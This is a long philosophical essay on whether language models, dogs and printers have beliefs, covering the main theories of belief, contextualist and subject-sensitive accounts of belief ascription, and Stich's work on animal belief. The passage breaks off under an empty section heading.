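# Whether AI systems and animals have beliefs, and how the answer depends on context

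## What belief is and what counts as a standard for it

In the philosophical sense, to believe something is to take it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that most beliefs are mundane. People believe that they have heads and that there is a mug on the desk, and they still believe these things while thinking about something else. Apart from a few philosophers who expect neuroscience to do away with the notion of belief, everyone agrees that adult humans have beliefs in this sense, but there is no such agreement about animals and machines.

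To show that dogs think, the philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story, quoted in the blog Notes from the Wired, about a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple. The dog misses the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. A second case is a language model, the kind of AI system inside chatbots such as ChatGPT, that outputs "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France. A third, from the essay *The concept of belief and the nature of abstraction*, is an office printer that lights its "out of paper" signal while its tray is full.

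People can agree on how the dog, the AI system and the printer behave and still disagree about whether they have beliefs. Malcolm held that a dog in this position thinks the cat is in the tree. Donald Davidson denied it because he thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* recounts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents is controversial. Office workers do say that a printer "thinks" the tray is empty, and people rarely correct them, though hardly anyone would seriously argue that it has beliefs.

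Some of these disagreements are about facts. If one observer thinks the dog would bark at any tree and another thinks it is after the cat, more watching will help. But two observers might agree on everything the dog does or would do and still disagree about whether it has a belief. They then disagree about what it takes to believe something. In this report, the ascriber is whoever says that something believes, and the subject is the person, animal or machine that the ascriber is talking about.

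### Propositions, credences and believers

A belief is an attitude toward a proposition, which a "that"-clause expresses and which can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Different attitudes can have the same proposition as their object, as when one person hopes that the cat is up the oak and another fears it. Philosophers call all of these propositional attitudes and discuss belief the most. They disagree about whether propositions are sentences, sets of possible worlds, or states of affairs. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, thinks the debate about animals can proceed without settling this, as long as there is something proposition-like for a thinker to be related to. The choice could still matter, because if propositions are linguistic, a creature without language might be unable to represent them.

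Belief seems to be all or nothing, while confidence comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. On the usual account of how credences relate to bets, she should pay at most $0.75 for a bet that pays $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing otherwise. Lotteries are a problem for defining belief as credence above some threshold. A person with one ticket in a large fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the matter as unsettled, while believing that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower. If that description of her is right, no threshold separates what she believes from what she doesn't.

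A subject can also lack one particular belief but have many others. Someone might grant that the dog has beliefs but deny that it believes the cat is up the oak, because it has no concept of an oak. With the printer, the doubt is whether it is a believer, meaning something that has any beliefs at all. Believing a single proposition is enough to make something a believer, though on some views nothing could have only one belief. Davidson argued that a belief about a cat requires many other beliefs about cats and related things, such as that they are animals and can move about.

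### Four theories of belief

Representationalism is probably the majority view among contemporary philosophers of mind. On this view, a subject believes p (where p stands for any proposition) only if it has an internal representation with the content p, ready for use in inference and planning. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". He argued partly from the fact that anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, which is to be expected if thoughts have parts that can be rearranged. Other representationalists prefer something more like a map. Fred Dretske started from biology. He held that an organism represents p if it contains a subsystem whose function is to enter a certain state only when p holds, and the subsystem is in that state. Certain marine bacteria meet this condition because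 they contain magnets that steer them towards oxygen-poor water. Dretske did not credit them with beliefs, for which he required many such systems, integrated with one another, acquired partly by associative learning and poised to guide behaviour. Representationalism has a standing difficulty with the number of beliefs people seem to have. Anyone who believes there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, and no mind stores all of that. Representationalists commonly reply that a subject implicitly believes whatever it can quickly derive from what it stores, though quickness is a matter of degree.

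For dispositionalists, belief depends on what a subject tends to do, and its inner structure is incidental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of this view with Rudolfo, an alien who becomes an American tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what is inside his head, yet it seems natural to say he believes that tax returns are due on 15 April. On traditional versions, believing p consists in tendencies such as assenting to p when asked, showing surprise if p turns out false and relying on p in one's plans. Roderick Chisholm objected that no such list works without reference to other mental states. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep rain off and wants to stay dry. Beliefs may also not show in behaviour, since a Muscovite who privately condemned Stalin's purges in 1937 might have shown no outward sign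 of it. Later dispositionalists mostly accepted these points. They appeal to a dispositional profile, the pattern of ways a subject tends to act, reason and feel, and some of them, including Eric Schwitzgebel, count unspoken inferences and felt surprise as part of it.

Interpretationists hold that what a subject believes depends on how an outside observer could interpret its behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) proposes that the observer treat the subject as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants given its beliefs. If a dog wants a cat and last saw it running towards an oak, the observer predicts that the dog will go to the oak. For Dennett, a believer just is a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively, and the subject believes p if p is among its beliefs in the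 most predictive interpretation. He considers the objection that a lectern might then count as a believer, since it behaves exactly as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He replies that the strategy adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put. He also denies that belief is merely a matter of the observer's perspective. Martian physicists who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement would still miss a real pattern if they failed to see that many different movements would have placed the same order. Whether predictive success is enough for belief remains in dispute. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that attributing beliefs to highly capable models predicts their behaviour well, but concedes that a sceptic could accept this and still deny that the models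 have beliefs.

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causes and effects, much as a device is a hard drive because of what it does for a computer, whatever it is made of. They often cite four causal links. Attending to a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red. Reflecting on propositions one believes typically causes belief in what plainly follows from them. The belief that an action would bring about some result, together with a desire for that result, causes an intention to act. And a belief tends to cause its holder to assert it when conditions favour sincerity. Functionalism overlaps with its rivals (Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist). Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *AI Wellbeing* that it gives no answer about AI systems until someone specifies the causal role that defines belief. If the role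 is drawn from everyday platitudes about belief, many kinds of system could fill it. Psychofunctionalists instead draw it from the scientific study of human cognition, so a machine with a very different internal organisation may not qualify, however well it behaves.

### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on a large amount of text. The network predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next fragment more probable. To produce text, a program runs the network on the text so far, picks a next fragment according to the resulting probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. The text that the model has received and produced so far is its context window. The weights normally stay fixed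 while the model is in use, so two conversations with the same model differ only in their context windows. An instance is a language model together with a particular context window.

A model with only this basic training continues whatever text it receives, and might follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further on examples and ratings of good replies, and by placing instructions in the context window before the user's words. An agent, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, adds a program around the model for observing, keeping records and planning. Their main example is a set of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent's observations are saved to a file as English sentences. The model scores these for importance, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions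 from them and writes a plan for the day, which goes into the same file. One agent whose starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there.

Someone who says "the AI believes it" could be referring to several different things. Whatever enables the model to output "Paris" is in the weights, which every instance shares. A user's name may appear only in one context window, in which case only that instance has it. The party plan is in a file outside the model and remains there when the context window is empty. The probability a model gives to a next word measures how likely that word is as a continuation of the text, and in a story about a badly informed schoolboy, the most likely continuation may be false. So a probability of 0.98 for "Paris" doesn't by itself show that the model has a credence of 0.98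 that Paris is the capital of France.

### Standards for belief

A standard for belief is a list of conditions, each paired with the degree to which a subject must meet it: (C₁, d₁), …, (Cₙ, dₙ). A subject meets the standard for a proposition p when it meets every condition Cᵢ with respect to p to at least degree dᵢ. The four theories supply different conditions, which can be compared using the printer because its workings are easy to describe in full.

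| Theory | Condition for believing p | What comes in degrees | The printer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | An internal state with the content p, ready for inference and planning | How swiftly the subject can derive p; how richly its representations connect | One sensor state, connected to almost nothing |
| Dispositionalism | Tendencies to act as though p, and on some versions to reason and feel accordingly | How many of the tendencies, and how reliable they are | Two tendencies: it stops printing and lights a signal |
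| Interpretationism | p appears in the most predictive interpretation of the subject as rational | How much predictive power the interpretation adds | No real gain over knowing how the printer works |
| Functionalism | A state with the typical causes and effects of belief | How many of the causal links hold, and how dependably | A sensor causes the state, but no desires or inferences connect with it |

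The printer does badly in every row, though for different reasons. *The concept of belief and the nature of abstraction* contrasts it with a person who runs out of paper and may buy more, put off the work or fly into a rage. The dog falls between the printer and the person. It will dig for a bone where it buried it, even after someone has taken the bone away, so it is fairly natural to say the dog has a belief. But it doesn't guard the spot except when hungry, so the information about the bone affects only a little of its behavior.

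Adding a condition to a standard, or requiring that a condition be met to a higher degree, makes the standard stricter, and whatever meets the stricter version also meets the laxer one. Standards built from different conditions can't be ranked this way. Suppose one functionalist requires the links from perception to belief and from belief and desire to action, while another requires assertion. A dog looks like a good candidate on the first standard but has no chance on the second. A text-only language model, which has no senses or body, looks better on the second, at least if its outputs count as assertions. So we can't place everything from printers to people on a single scale and treat ascribers as differing only in where they draw the line.

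Choosing a theory doesn't settle the standard either. Davidson and Dennett were both interpretationists, but Davidson required language, while Dennett was willing to apply his interpretive strategy to most mammals and even to clams. Roskies sees nothing in interpretationism itself that justifies requiring language, since much of what animals do without words can also be interpreted. Normativists add a different kind of condition, which is compatible with most of the theories. They hold that a state is a belief only if it is in some way defective when it is false, unjustified, or doesn't fit with the subject's other attitudes. Grace Helton requires that believers be able to update their beliefs rationally.

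The degrees are harder to specify than the conditions. Dennett imagines improving a thermostat by giving it an eye that can pick out shivering people, then enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, then the job of choosing and buying the boiler's fuel. At the start, its states could just as well be about the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, since the same mechanism would control either. Each addition rules out some of these interpretations until in practice, though never in principle, only one is left. Dennett is then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room, but he doesn't specify which addition is enough. Dretske was blunter about his own theory. He thought that exactly how rich an organism's representations must be before it has beliefs was a dispute about terminology.

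## How the standards for "believes" could shift with context

The word "believes" may not have a fixed cut-off. Speakers may set it differently in different conversations, which would explain why nobody can say how much a thermostat or an organism needs before it has beliefs. The word "tall" works this way. In *Contextualism preserved*, Kirkpatrick imagines one person saying "John is tall" in a conversation about jockeys and another saying "John is not tall" in a conversation about basketball players. Both can be right, even though they are talking about the same John and agree about his height.

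Contextualism about "believes" is the view that the standards a subject must meet for the word to apply vary with the context of ascription. That context is the conversation in which someone ascribes a belief, including its purposes, stakes and shared assumptions. Philosophers developed most of the concepts and arguments for this view in debates about "knows".

### The model case: "knows"

In Keith DeRose's best-known example, a couple drive past their bank on a Friday afternoon and see long queues. The husband suggests coming back on Saturday. He says he knows the bank will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. DeRose thinks this claim is true if little depends on the deposit. In a second version, a large cheque will bounce unless the money is in the account by Monday, and the wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours. The husband now admits that he doesn't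 know. DeRose thinks this is also true, although the husband has the same evidence and the bank will be open on Saturday.

DeRose, Stewart Cohen and David Lewis concluded that the standards for "knows" are higher in some conversations than in others. On Lewis's version, a person knows p if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which p is false, except those that the people ascribing the knowledge are properly ignoring. Mentioning a possibility normally stops them from ignoring it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology* explains how contextualists apply this to scepticism. On their view, "I know that I have hands" is true in ordinary conversation but becomes false once a sceptic asks how the speaker can tell that she isn't a brain in a vat, which would have the same experiences.

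The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* distinguishes theories on which the standards for knowledge depend on the attributor's situation from theories on which they depend on the subject's. DeRose's example doesn't favor either kind of theory, because the husband is talking about himself and is therefore both attributor and subject.

### The thesis for "believes"

For belief, the thesis is this:

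When a speaker says "S believes that p", the sentence is true if and only if S meets, with respect to p, the standard for belief set by the speaker's context.

If context determines which conditions S must meet to count as believing that p, and to what degree, then two people can agree on every fact about S while one truly says "S believes that p" and the other truly says "S does not believe that p". This happens when S meets the standards set by the first speaker's context but not those set by the second's.

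Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, defends a view close to this one. He holds that believing something means matching the cluster of dispositions that people associate with that belief "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects", and that what counts as appropriate varies with context. His respects and degrees correspond to the conditions and degrees in σ(c).

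*How we ascribe beliefs to others* (Jones 2008) gives a more explicit version, which treats every ascription as the answer to a question that somebody asks for a purpose. "A believes that S" is true in a context if and only if it is a good answer to that question. Jones borrows an example from Schwitzgebel about Ellen, who is learning Spanish. She will sincerely assert that all Spanish nouns ending in "-a" are feminine. She has also met masculine nouns with that ending and uses them correctly, but they never come to mind when she considers the rule. Jones thinks "Ellen believes the rule" is false if the questioner wants to know how well she will manage a talk in Spanish, but true if he wants to know what she will teach a class of beginners.

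On these accounts, context doesn't always affect whether a subject counts as having a belief. Jones describes an "ideal agent" who has every disposition that people associate with a belief. This agent has whichever dispositions a questioner cares about, so it counts as having the belief in every context. He suspects that philosophers thought belief ascriptions didn't depend on context because they concentrated on agents like this. Schwitzgebel adds that a person with none of the dispositions never counts as having the belief. Context can make a difference only for subjects with some of the dispositions but not all, which on most accounts include dogs and language models.

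Jones's condition has the awkward result, though, that even an office printer can count as thinking something. If someone asks why the printer has stopped, "It thinks the tray is empty" is a good answer, so the condition makes it true. Contextualists who find this too generous can say that belief requires some minimum in every context, such as a state that connects with other states in inference. They must then explain what the minimum is, which brings back part of the original problem.

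### One language model and two conversations

Ana is debugging an agent built on a language model. A customer asked for a hotel in the capital of France, and the agent searched in Paris, although the only French address in the customer's file is in Lyon. When a colleague asks why, Ana says, "The model believes that Paris is the capital." Her colleague can now predict that the agent will look up trains to Paris next.

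Ben is deciding whether users should rely on the same model's sincerity, so he wants to know whether it says things because it takes them to be true. Suppose the model does not intend to inform anyone, and would agree that Lyon was the capital of France if a user insisted long enough. (A real model might do better on both counts.) Ben says, "The model does not believe that Paris is the capital. It outputs whatever fits the conversation."

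Let p be the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. The two standards could be set out like this:

- Ana's standard, A: p reliably guides the system's searches and plans.
- Ben's standard, B: p reliably guides the system's searches and plans; the system asserts p in order to inform; and it goes on accepting p when a user merely insists otherwise.

Ana's sentence is true if the model meets A with respect to p, and Ben's is true if it does not meet B with respect to p. The model meets A but not B, so both sentences are true. They don't contradict each other, because Ben doesn't deny what Ana affirms. Similarly, a man who is 175 cm tall is over a threshold of 170 cm and under one of 180 cm. Ana's sentence would be false if she repeated it in Ben's meeting, even though nothing about the model had changed. Nobody can truly say, in a single context, that the model both believes p and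 does not believe it.

Jones and Schwitzgebel were writing about people, so this application to AI is a reconstruction from the general theory. Listeners may also feel that Ana and Ben really disagree, that Ana is speaking loosely, or that they are using "believes" in two senses, and each reaction suggests a rival explanation.

Published work on AI has come close to contextualism without quite adopting it. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel proposes a new term, belief\*, for a state with the behavioural side of belief, whether or not it involves consciousness. He recommends ascribing belief\* whenever the ascription is good enough "for the purposes at hand". For example, if someone moves a nursing robot's pills while it is out of the room, it will be natural to say that the robot thinks the pills are still in the drawer, and this will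 explain why it goes there. But he applies this standard only to belief\*, and holds that in present English such a robot would be at best an in-between case of a believer. He expects people to drop the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce, and the word "belief" to change its meaning as a result. A contextualist would say that the existing meaning already allows the robot to count as a believer in some conversations.

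Other proposals let the answer vary with something other than the conversation. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice gives a defeasible basis for ascribing beliefs and desires to language models, but urges more caution about consciousness, so the answer depends on the kind of mental state. In *Alief or belief?*, Albahari (2014) defends what she calls a contextual view of people who sincerely endorse one thing while acting or feeling as if the opposite were true, such as someone with a fear of heights stepping onto a glass platform. On her view, the right analysis depends on the case, regardless of who is describing it.

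### What exactly might shift

Ana and Ben differ over what kind of thing the model has to be. Contextualists about belief have more often discussed how confident the subject must be and how closely the "that"-clause must match the subject's state.

Epistemologists writing about these shifts have mostly focused on confidence. On a shifting-threshold view, you believe p if your credence in p is above some threshold, which rises with the practical importance of p. Clarke, in *Assertion, Belief, and Context*, finds versions of this view in Henry Kyburg, Brian Weatherson, Dorit Ganson, Scott Sturgeon, and Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. He also quotes a related example from Robert Nozick. Nozick would include his new junior colleague without hesitation if asked to list the people in the building who are not child molesters. But if he needed someone to look after his young child for two weeks,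 he would start to consider the probability that the colleague is one. If the threshold can also differ from one proposition to another, the woman with the lottery ticket can believe that her son is at school without believing that the ticket will lose.

Mark Richard (1995), in *Defective Contexts, Accommodation, and Normalization*, summarises his account roughly as follows: "x believes that S" is true if x has a belief that the sentence S renders well, and what makes a rendering good varies with context. For example, Lois Lane accepts the sentence "Superman can fly". Whether she believes that Clark Kent can fly depends on whether "Clark Kent" is an acceptable translation of her "Superman" in the current conversation.

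Another of Jones's examples doesn't rely on comic-book identities. A woman ducks behind a wall because a boy is about to throw a stone at her, and she doesn't recognise him as her nephew Mike. An onlooker who can see that the boy is Mike asks why she ducked. "She believed that Mike was about to throw a stone at her" is a good explanation, and Jones judges it true. If the onlooker thinks Mike is indoors watching television, the same sentence baffles him, and Jones judges it false. Malcolm's dog can be treated similarly. "The dog believes that the cat is up the oak" may describe the dog's state well enough if we want to know which tree it will bark at, but badly if we want to know how it classifies trees.

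Theodore Sider and Scott Soames object that Richard's account goes wrong when speakers unknowingly ascribe beliefs to the same person twice. They might report what Odile believes and what the woman in the corner believes, unaware that she is Odile. The conversation could then supply conflicting instructions for translating her thoughts. Richard answers that such confusion also affects words like "dirty" and "round". Two speakers may have quite different model cases in mind without knowing it, and this is no reason to deny that what counts as dirty varies with context. More generally, Crimmins reports in *Context in the Attitudes* a growing consensus that the truth conditions of attitude reports are "radically" context-sensitive.

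Neither that consensus nor the arguments about confidence settle what kind of subject a believer has to be. In the bank case, higher stakes call for better evidence. Ben's stakes may be higher than Ana's, but a model with a credence of 0.9999 in p would still fail his standard if it never asserted anything in order to inform. He adds two conditions to Ana's standard, so no rise in the model's confidence would satisfy him. English grammar also offers less support for a shifting standard with "believes" than with "tall". People say "tall for a jockey", and they say "firmly believes" to mark confidence, but they don't say that a dog "believes, for a dog".

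Ellen's case is better evidence because the questioner's purpose changes which of her abilities count, and her confidence doesn't matter. But she is a conscious human being with many other beliefs. To extend the argument from her to a language model, a contextualist has to hold that a conversation can drop an entire category of conditions for belief. Jones's account allows this, since it counts only what the questioner wants to know. Schwitzgebel's doesn't, at least for conscious experience, which he thinks is so central to what people care about in belief that anything without it is at most an in-between believer. So whether contextualism can make Ana's sentence literally true depends on how many of the usual conditions a conversation can set aside.

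### Clarke's argument from sincere assertion

Clarke argues that belief depends on context in another way. He starts from the platitude that a speaker who asserts p is sincere if and only if they believe p. He then adds Robert Stalnaker's picture of conversation, in which the participants take certain things for granted (the common ground) and speakers make assertions to narrow the possibilities that remain open.

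Amanda sees a large gull in an inland garden. She assumes, and thinks everyone present assumes, that great black-backed gulls don't come so far from the sea. She says, "It's a black-backed gull," intending to rule out everything except a lesser black-backed gull. She tells the two species apart by their legs, which she can't see, so nearer the coast she would have had to take both possibilities seriously and suspend judgement between them. The intended effect of her words therefore depends on which possibilities she takes to be open.

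What she counts as having asserted doesn't depend on this. Hugh glimpses a headline and says, "Firefly won the election," in one conversation where everyone knows that the vote was for president of Freedonia and in another where everyone knows that it was for prime minister. Intuitively he asserts the same thing both times. Let p be the proposition that a speaker's words express, and let C be the set of possibilities that she thinks the common ground leaves open. The intended content of her assertion, p′, is the part of C in which p is true:

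p′ = p ∩ C

Clarke's argument then runs:

1. The speaker has asserted that p.
2. An assertion that p is sincere if and only if the speaker believes p.
3. So the speaker is sincere if and only if she believes p.
4. She is also sincere if and only if she has a belief that matches what she intends the assertion to convey.
5. What she intends to convey is p′.
6. So she is sincere if and only if she has a belief with the content p′.
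7. So she believes p if and only if she has a belief with the content p′.

Since p′ changes when C changes, whether a speaker believes p depends on which alternatives she is taking seriously. C has to be the set of possibilities she thinks are open, because she can be wrong about the common ground. For example, Moe has been asking all day whether his bank might have changed its Saturday hours. Curly hasn't heard any of this. He was at the bank on a Saturday two weeks ago, and he tells Moe that it is open on Saturdays. In effect, Curly has assured Moe that the hours haven't changed, though Curly has no opinion about that. He is still sincere, because he only meant to tell Moe the normal hours.

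Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore challenge the platitude in step 2 by denying that speakers must believe everything they sincerely say. Clarke replies that he needs the platitude only for normal cases. A critic could also accept the platitude but say that Curly changes his mind if he stops being sure when Moe mentions that banks change their hours. For Clarke, the state underlying Curly's beliefs stays the same, and it amounts to belief when Curly ignores the possibility of new hours but not when he considers it. The sceptic's brain-in-a-vat scenario removes people's belief that they have hands in the same way, by making them consider an alternative that they can't rule out. Clarke doubts that it would work on his grandmother, who probably wouldn't take it seriously.

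This is subject-sensitivism, the view that whether a subject believes something varies with the subject's own situation. Clarke says his claim is about belief itself, not the word "believes". His view differs from contextualism when the person ascribing the belief is not the subject. Suppose that nobody has mentioned changed hours to Curly, and two strangers discuss him in separate conversations with different stakes. If one says that Curly believes the bank will be open and the other says that he doesn't, a contextualist can accept that both are right. On Clarke's view they can't both be right, because Curly's alternatives are the same whoever is talking about him. If Moe raises the possibility of changed hours with Curly, whether Curly has the belief may change, even though the strangers' conversations stay the same.

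Subject-sensitivism therefore can't make Ana and Ben both right about the same instance of the model at the same time, but it could explain why one instance believes something and another doesn't. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that a language model's beliefs are far less stable than those of animals or humans, and that text in the context window easily changes them. Adding a message that casts doubt on p changes the instance being described, much as Moe's question would change Curly. Anyone looking for evidence of contextualism in how people talk about AI has to hold the context window fixed and vary only the ascriber's conversation. Otherwise, two people who seem to apply different standards to "the model" may be describing different instances.

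It is also unclear how far Clarke's argument applies beyond people. A dog asserts nothing, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Clarke finds it "entirely unappealing" to suppose that only beliefs people are asserting depend on context, but admits he has no argument against this. A language model does produce sentences, but Ana and Ben's colleagues would be arguing partly about whether it has intentions about a common ground.

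### Reports carried from one conversation to another

Ana writes "The model believes that Paris is the capital" in a bug report, and Ben reads it six months later. If he interprets "believes" by his own standard instead of hers, he can form a false belief from a true sentence. John Hawthorne and Timothy Williamson have built an objection to contextualism on cases like this. Kirkpatrick explains the objection with a picture of memory in which each person has a "belief box" full of sentences. "1 + 1 = 2" is safe to store because it expresses the same thing in every context. "It is raining here", stored in Oxford, expresses something different once its owner reaches Cambridge. She can replace "here" with "in Oxford" if she knows where she was. But to store "John is tall" safely, she would need to know which standard the speaker was using, and people often don't know that or soon forget it. Williamson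 adds that if a context-free substitute were always available, there would be little need for the context-sensitive sentence.

Kirkpatrick answers with ideas from Stalnaker, Lewis and David Kaplan. On Kaplan's account, a sentence's meaning together with a context determines a proposition. Stalnaker represents what someone believes as a set of possible worlds, those compatible with everything she believes, and learning a proposition removes the worlds in which it is false. (Taken literally, this makes everyone believe all the logical consequences of their beliefs.) What people store is then the proposition, and they can forget the sentence. Suppose John doesn't know his height, which is 175 cm, and Mary tells him that he is tall in a conversation where the threshold is 170 cm. If s is his belief state beforehand, his new state is

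s′ = s ∩ {w : John is taller than 170 cm in w}

Later he joins a conversation where the threshold is 180 cm. He can no longer express what he learned by saying "I am tall", but s′ is the same set as before and he has lost no information.

A listener who doesn't know the speaker's standard can still learn something. On Kirkpatrick's account, she should keep every world in which the sentence is true on at least one of the standards the speaker may have been using. If Ben thinks that Ana was using either A or B, he should keep the worlds in which the model meets A or B. Whatever meets B also meets A, so he should conclude only that the model meets A. If the two standards had consisted of unrelated conditions, he could have concluded only that the model met at least one of them.

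Kirkpatrick also argues that if the objection worked, it would count equally against the context-sensitivity of "this" and "that", which almost nobody denies. I think this is a good reply to the claim that words that shift with context can't preserve information, but it doesn't show that people handle "believes" as the theory requires.

Ben has to notice that Ana may have been using a different standard. Anyone unsure about "tall" can ask "For a jockey?", but readers of bug reports don't usually ask what standard the writer had in mind for "believes". Williamson directs his objection at words like this, whose context-sensitivity is not obvious to ordinary speakers. Ana could prevent the mistake without using "believes" at all, by writing that the model reliably uses the proposition in its searches and plans.

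## Similarity to ourselves as the standard: the dispute over animal belief

In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979), the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that the question in his title has no answer. By 1983 he had changed his mind. He now thought that the truth of a belief report depends on the conversation, so "Fido believes that the squirrel is up the oak tree" could be true in one conversation and false in another, even when both are about the same dog at the same moment. On both views, much depends on how closely the dog resembles the people talking about it.

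### Fido's bone

Stich starts with the case for animal belief. A man sees his wife put some beer in the fridge. Hours later, while eating salty crisps, he says he would like a beer and goes to get one. We can't plausibly explain this without mentioning what he believes and wants. The same goes for a dog, if we leave out the remark and replace the beer with something the dog likes. The higher animals resemble us so closely in behaviour and ancestry that Stich finds it hard to see how a psychology of beliefs and desires could be right for people but wrong for these animals.

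The case for saying no begins when someone asks what exactly the dog believes. Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. But Fido has no idea where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. A plastic bone with the right flavouring would fool him, and nobody could explain to him what was wrong with it. We wouldn't say that a human being this ignorant about bones, and this impossible to teach, had beliefs about bones. The same goes for meat, yards and burying. Set out in steps, the argument is:

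1. A state is a belief only if we can say what its content is, by completing the sentence "S believes that …".
2. We can do this only if S has a broad network of related beliefs much like our own.
3. A dog has no such network about bones, trees or anything else we might mention.
4. So no sentence of ours gives the content of a dog's state.
5. So dogs have no beliefs.

David Armstrong hoped that animal psychologists would discover a dog's concepts and so tell us what it believes. Stich replies that this wouldn't help. Suppose they found the exact properties of shape, texture and chemistry that trigger Fido's bone-recognising behaviour, and called them P₁ to Pₙ. "Fido believes there is an object with properties P₁ to Pₙ in front of him" would be a worse report than the one about the bone, because only someone who knew a good deal of geometry and chemistry could believe that.

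Stich accepts steps 2 to 4 but doubts step 1. He imagines a scientist of the distant future teaching students a theory that is accepted in her day but radically different from anything we know. No sentence of ours gives the content of what she tells them. If step 1 is right, she isn't expressing any beliefs, which Stich thinks is absurd. But giving up step 1 also raises problems. If nobody can say what a belief's content is, it is unclear what would make the belief true. And if such beliefs are neither true nor false, it is hard to say what would make an inference from one to another rational.

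Stich calls the question moot because he thinks our concept of belief doesn't settle whether step 1 is right. The concept gives beliefs two features, the kind of causal role that functionalists describe and contents that we can state. The people we normally talk about have states with both features, so speakers have never had to decide what to say when a state has only the first. Stich could answer no only if the concept made stateable content necessary for belief, but he thinks it is only a relatively central feature. He ends by paraphrasing his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

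### Belief reports as comparisons

In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter from 1983, Stich no longer asks whether a subject's beliefs are enough like ours for us to state their content. He builds the comparison into the meaning of the report. Suppose someone says, "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury." On his analysis, the speaker is claiming that Andrea has a belief, and is also putting on a very short play, in which she says "lead floats on mercury" as though she were asserting it. The play shows the listener which belief she means. In general, "S believes that p" comes to this:

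S is in a belief state similar to the one that would normally lie behind my own saying "p".

"Normally" restricts the comparison to sincere, straightforward assertion, which Stich assumes has a typical kind of cause. He uses "would" because the speaker needn't believe p herself, and perhaps nobody has ever asserted it. His example of such a claim is "Buckingham Palace is full of pickles."

Stich asks only for similarity because of cases like that of Mrs T, which he describes in the preceding chapter, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*. As a young woman, she was deeply shocked by the assassination of President McKinley. In old age she gradually lost her memory. In Stich's somewhat idealised account, she could still say, shortly before her death, that McKinley was assassinated, but she didn't know what an assassination was, whether McKinley was alive, or what dying is.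 Nearly everyone Stich asked said that she no longer believed McKinley was assassinated. Yet there was no point at which she stopped believing it, because her state became less and less like the one that other people express with those words.

Stich compares belief states in three respects. The most basic is their causal pattern, meaning what would produce them and what they would lead to. He gives the example of Peter, who is colour-blind. When Peter works as a shop clerk and the story is about what he can see, it sounds natural to say he doesn't really believe a ball is red. Later he becomes a night watchman, and the story is about which lever will prevent an explosion. Here people readily say he believes the lever is red, because his reasoning about it is normal.

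The second respect is the surrounding beliefs. Boris and Marie both say that abstract art is bourgeois. They agree about what is bourgeois but have very different ideas about abstract art. Whether they count as sharing a belief depends on which of these two concepts matters in the conversation. The third respect is reference. When Tom, a modern American, says "Ike was a politician", he is talking about Eisenhower, but a Victorian Englishman could have used the same words about someone called Reginald Angell-James. If it matters who "Ike" is, the two men have different beliefs, however alike their mental states are otherwise. Stich thinks a word's reference depends partly on the history of the speaker's use of it and partly on how their community uses it.

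The conversation determines how much each respect counts, as it does when people compare countries. The Soviet Union was more like Canada in climate and more like Cuba in politics. Stich gives no formula for combining the three respects, but a simple one would be a weighted sum. In a context c, the report is true if and only if

w₁(c) × causal similarity + w₂(c) × similarity of surrounding beliefs + w₃(c) × similarity of reference ≥ t(c)

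where the context sets both the weights and the threshold t. This differs from a standard made up of separate conditions, because a subject that does badly in one respect can make up for it in another.

In one of Stich's examples, two quiz show producers are choosing a question that little Alice won't be able to answer. One suggests Einstein's equation, but the other has interviewed her and objects that she knows that E = mc². This seems true, though it would seem false if they needed someone to use the equation to solve a problem. Stich also imagines telling Mrs T that her husband is receiving electric shocks, which she can stop by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button, and Stich finds it almost impossible to deny that she does this because she believes McKinley was assassinated. But she might believe only that the sentence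 "McKinley was assassinated" is true, which would be enough for her to choose the red button. If so, her case doesn't show that the standard has changed.

### One dog in two conversations

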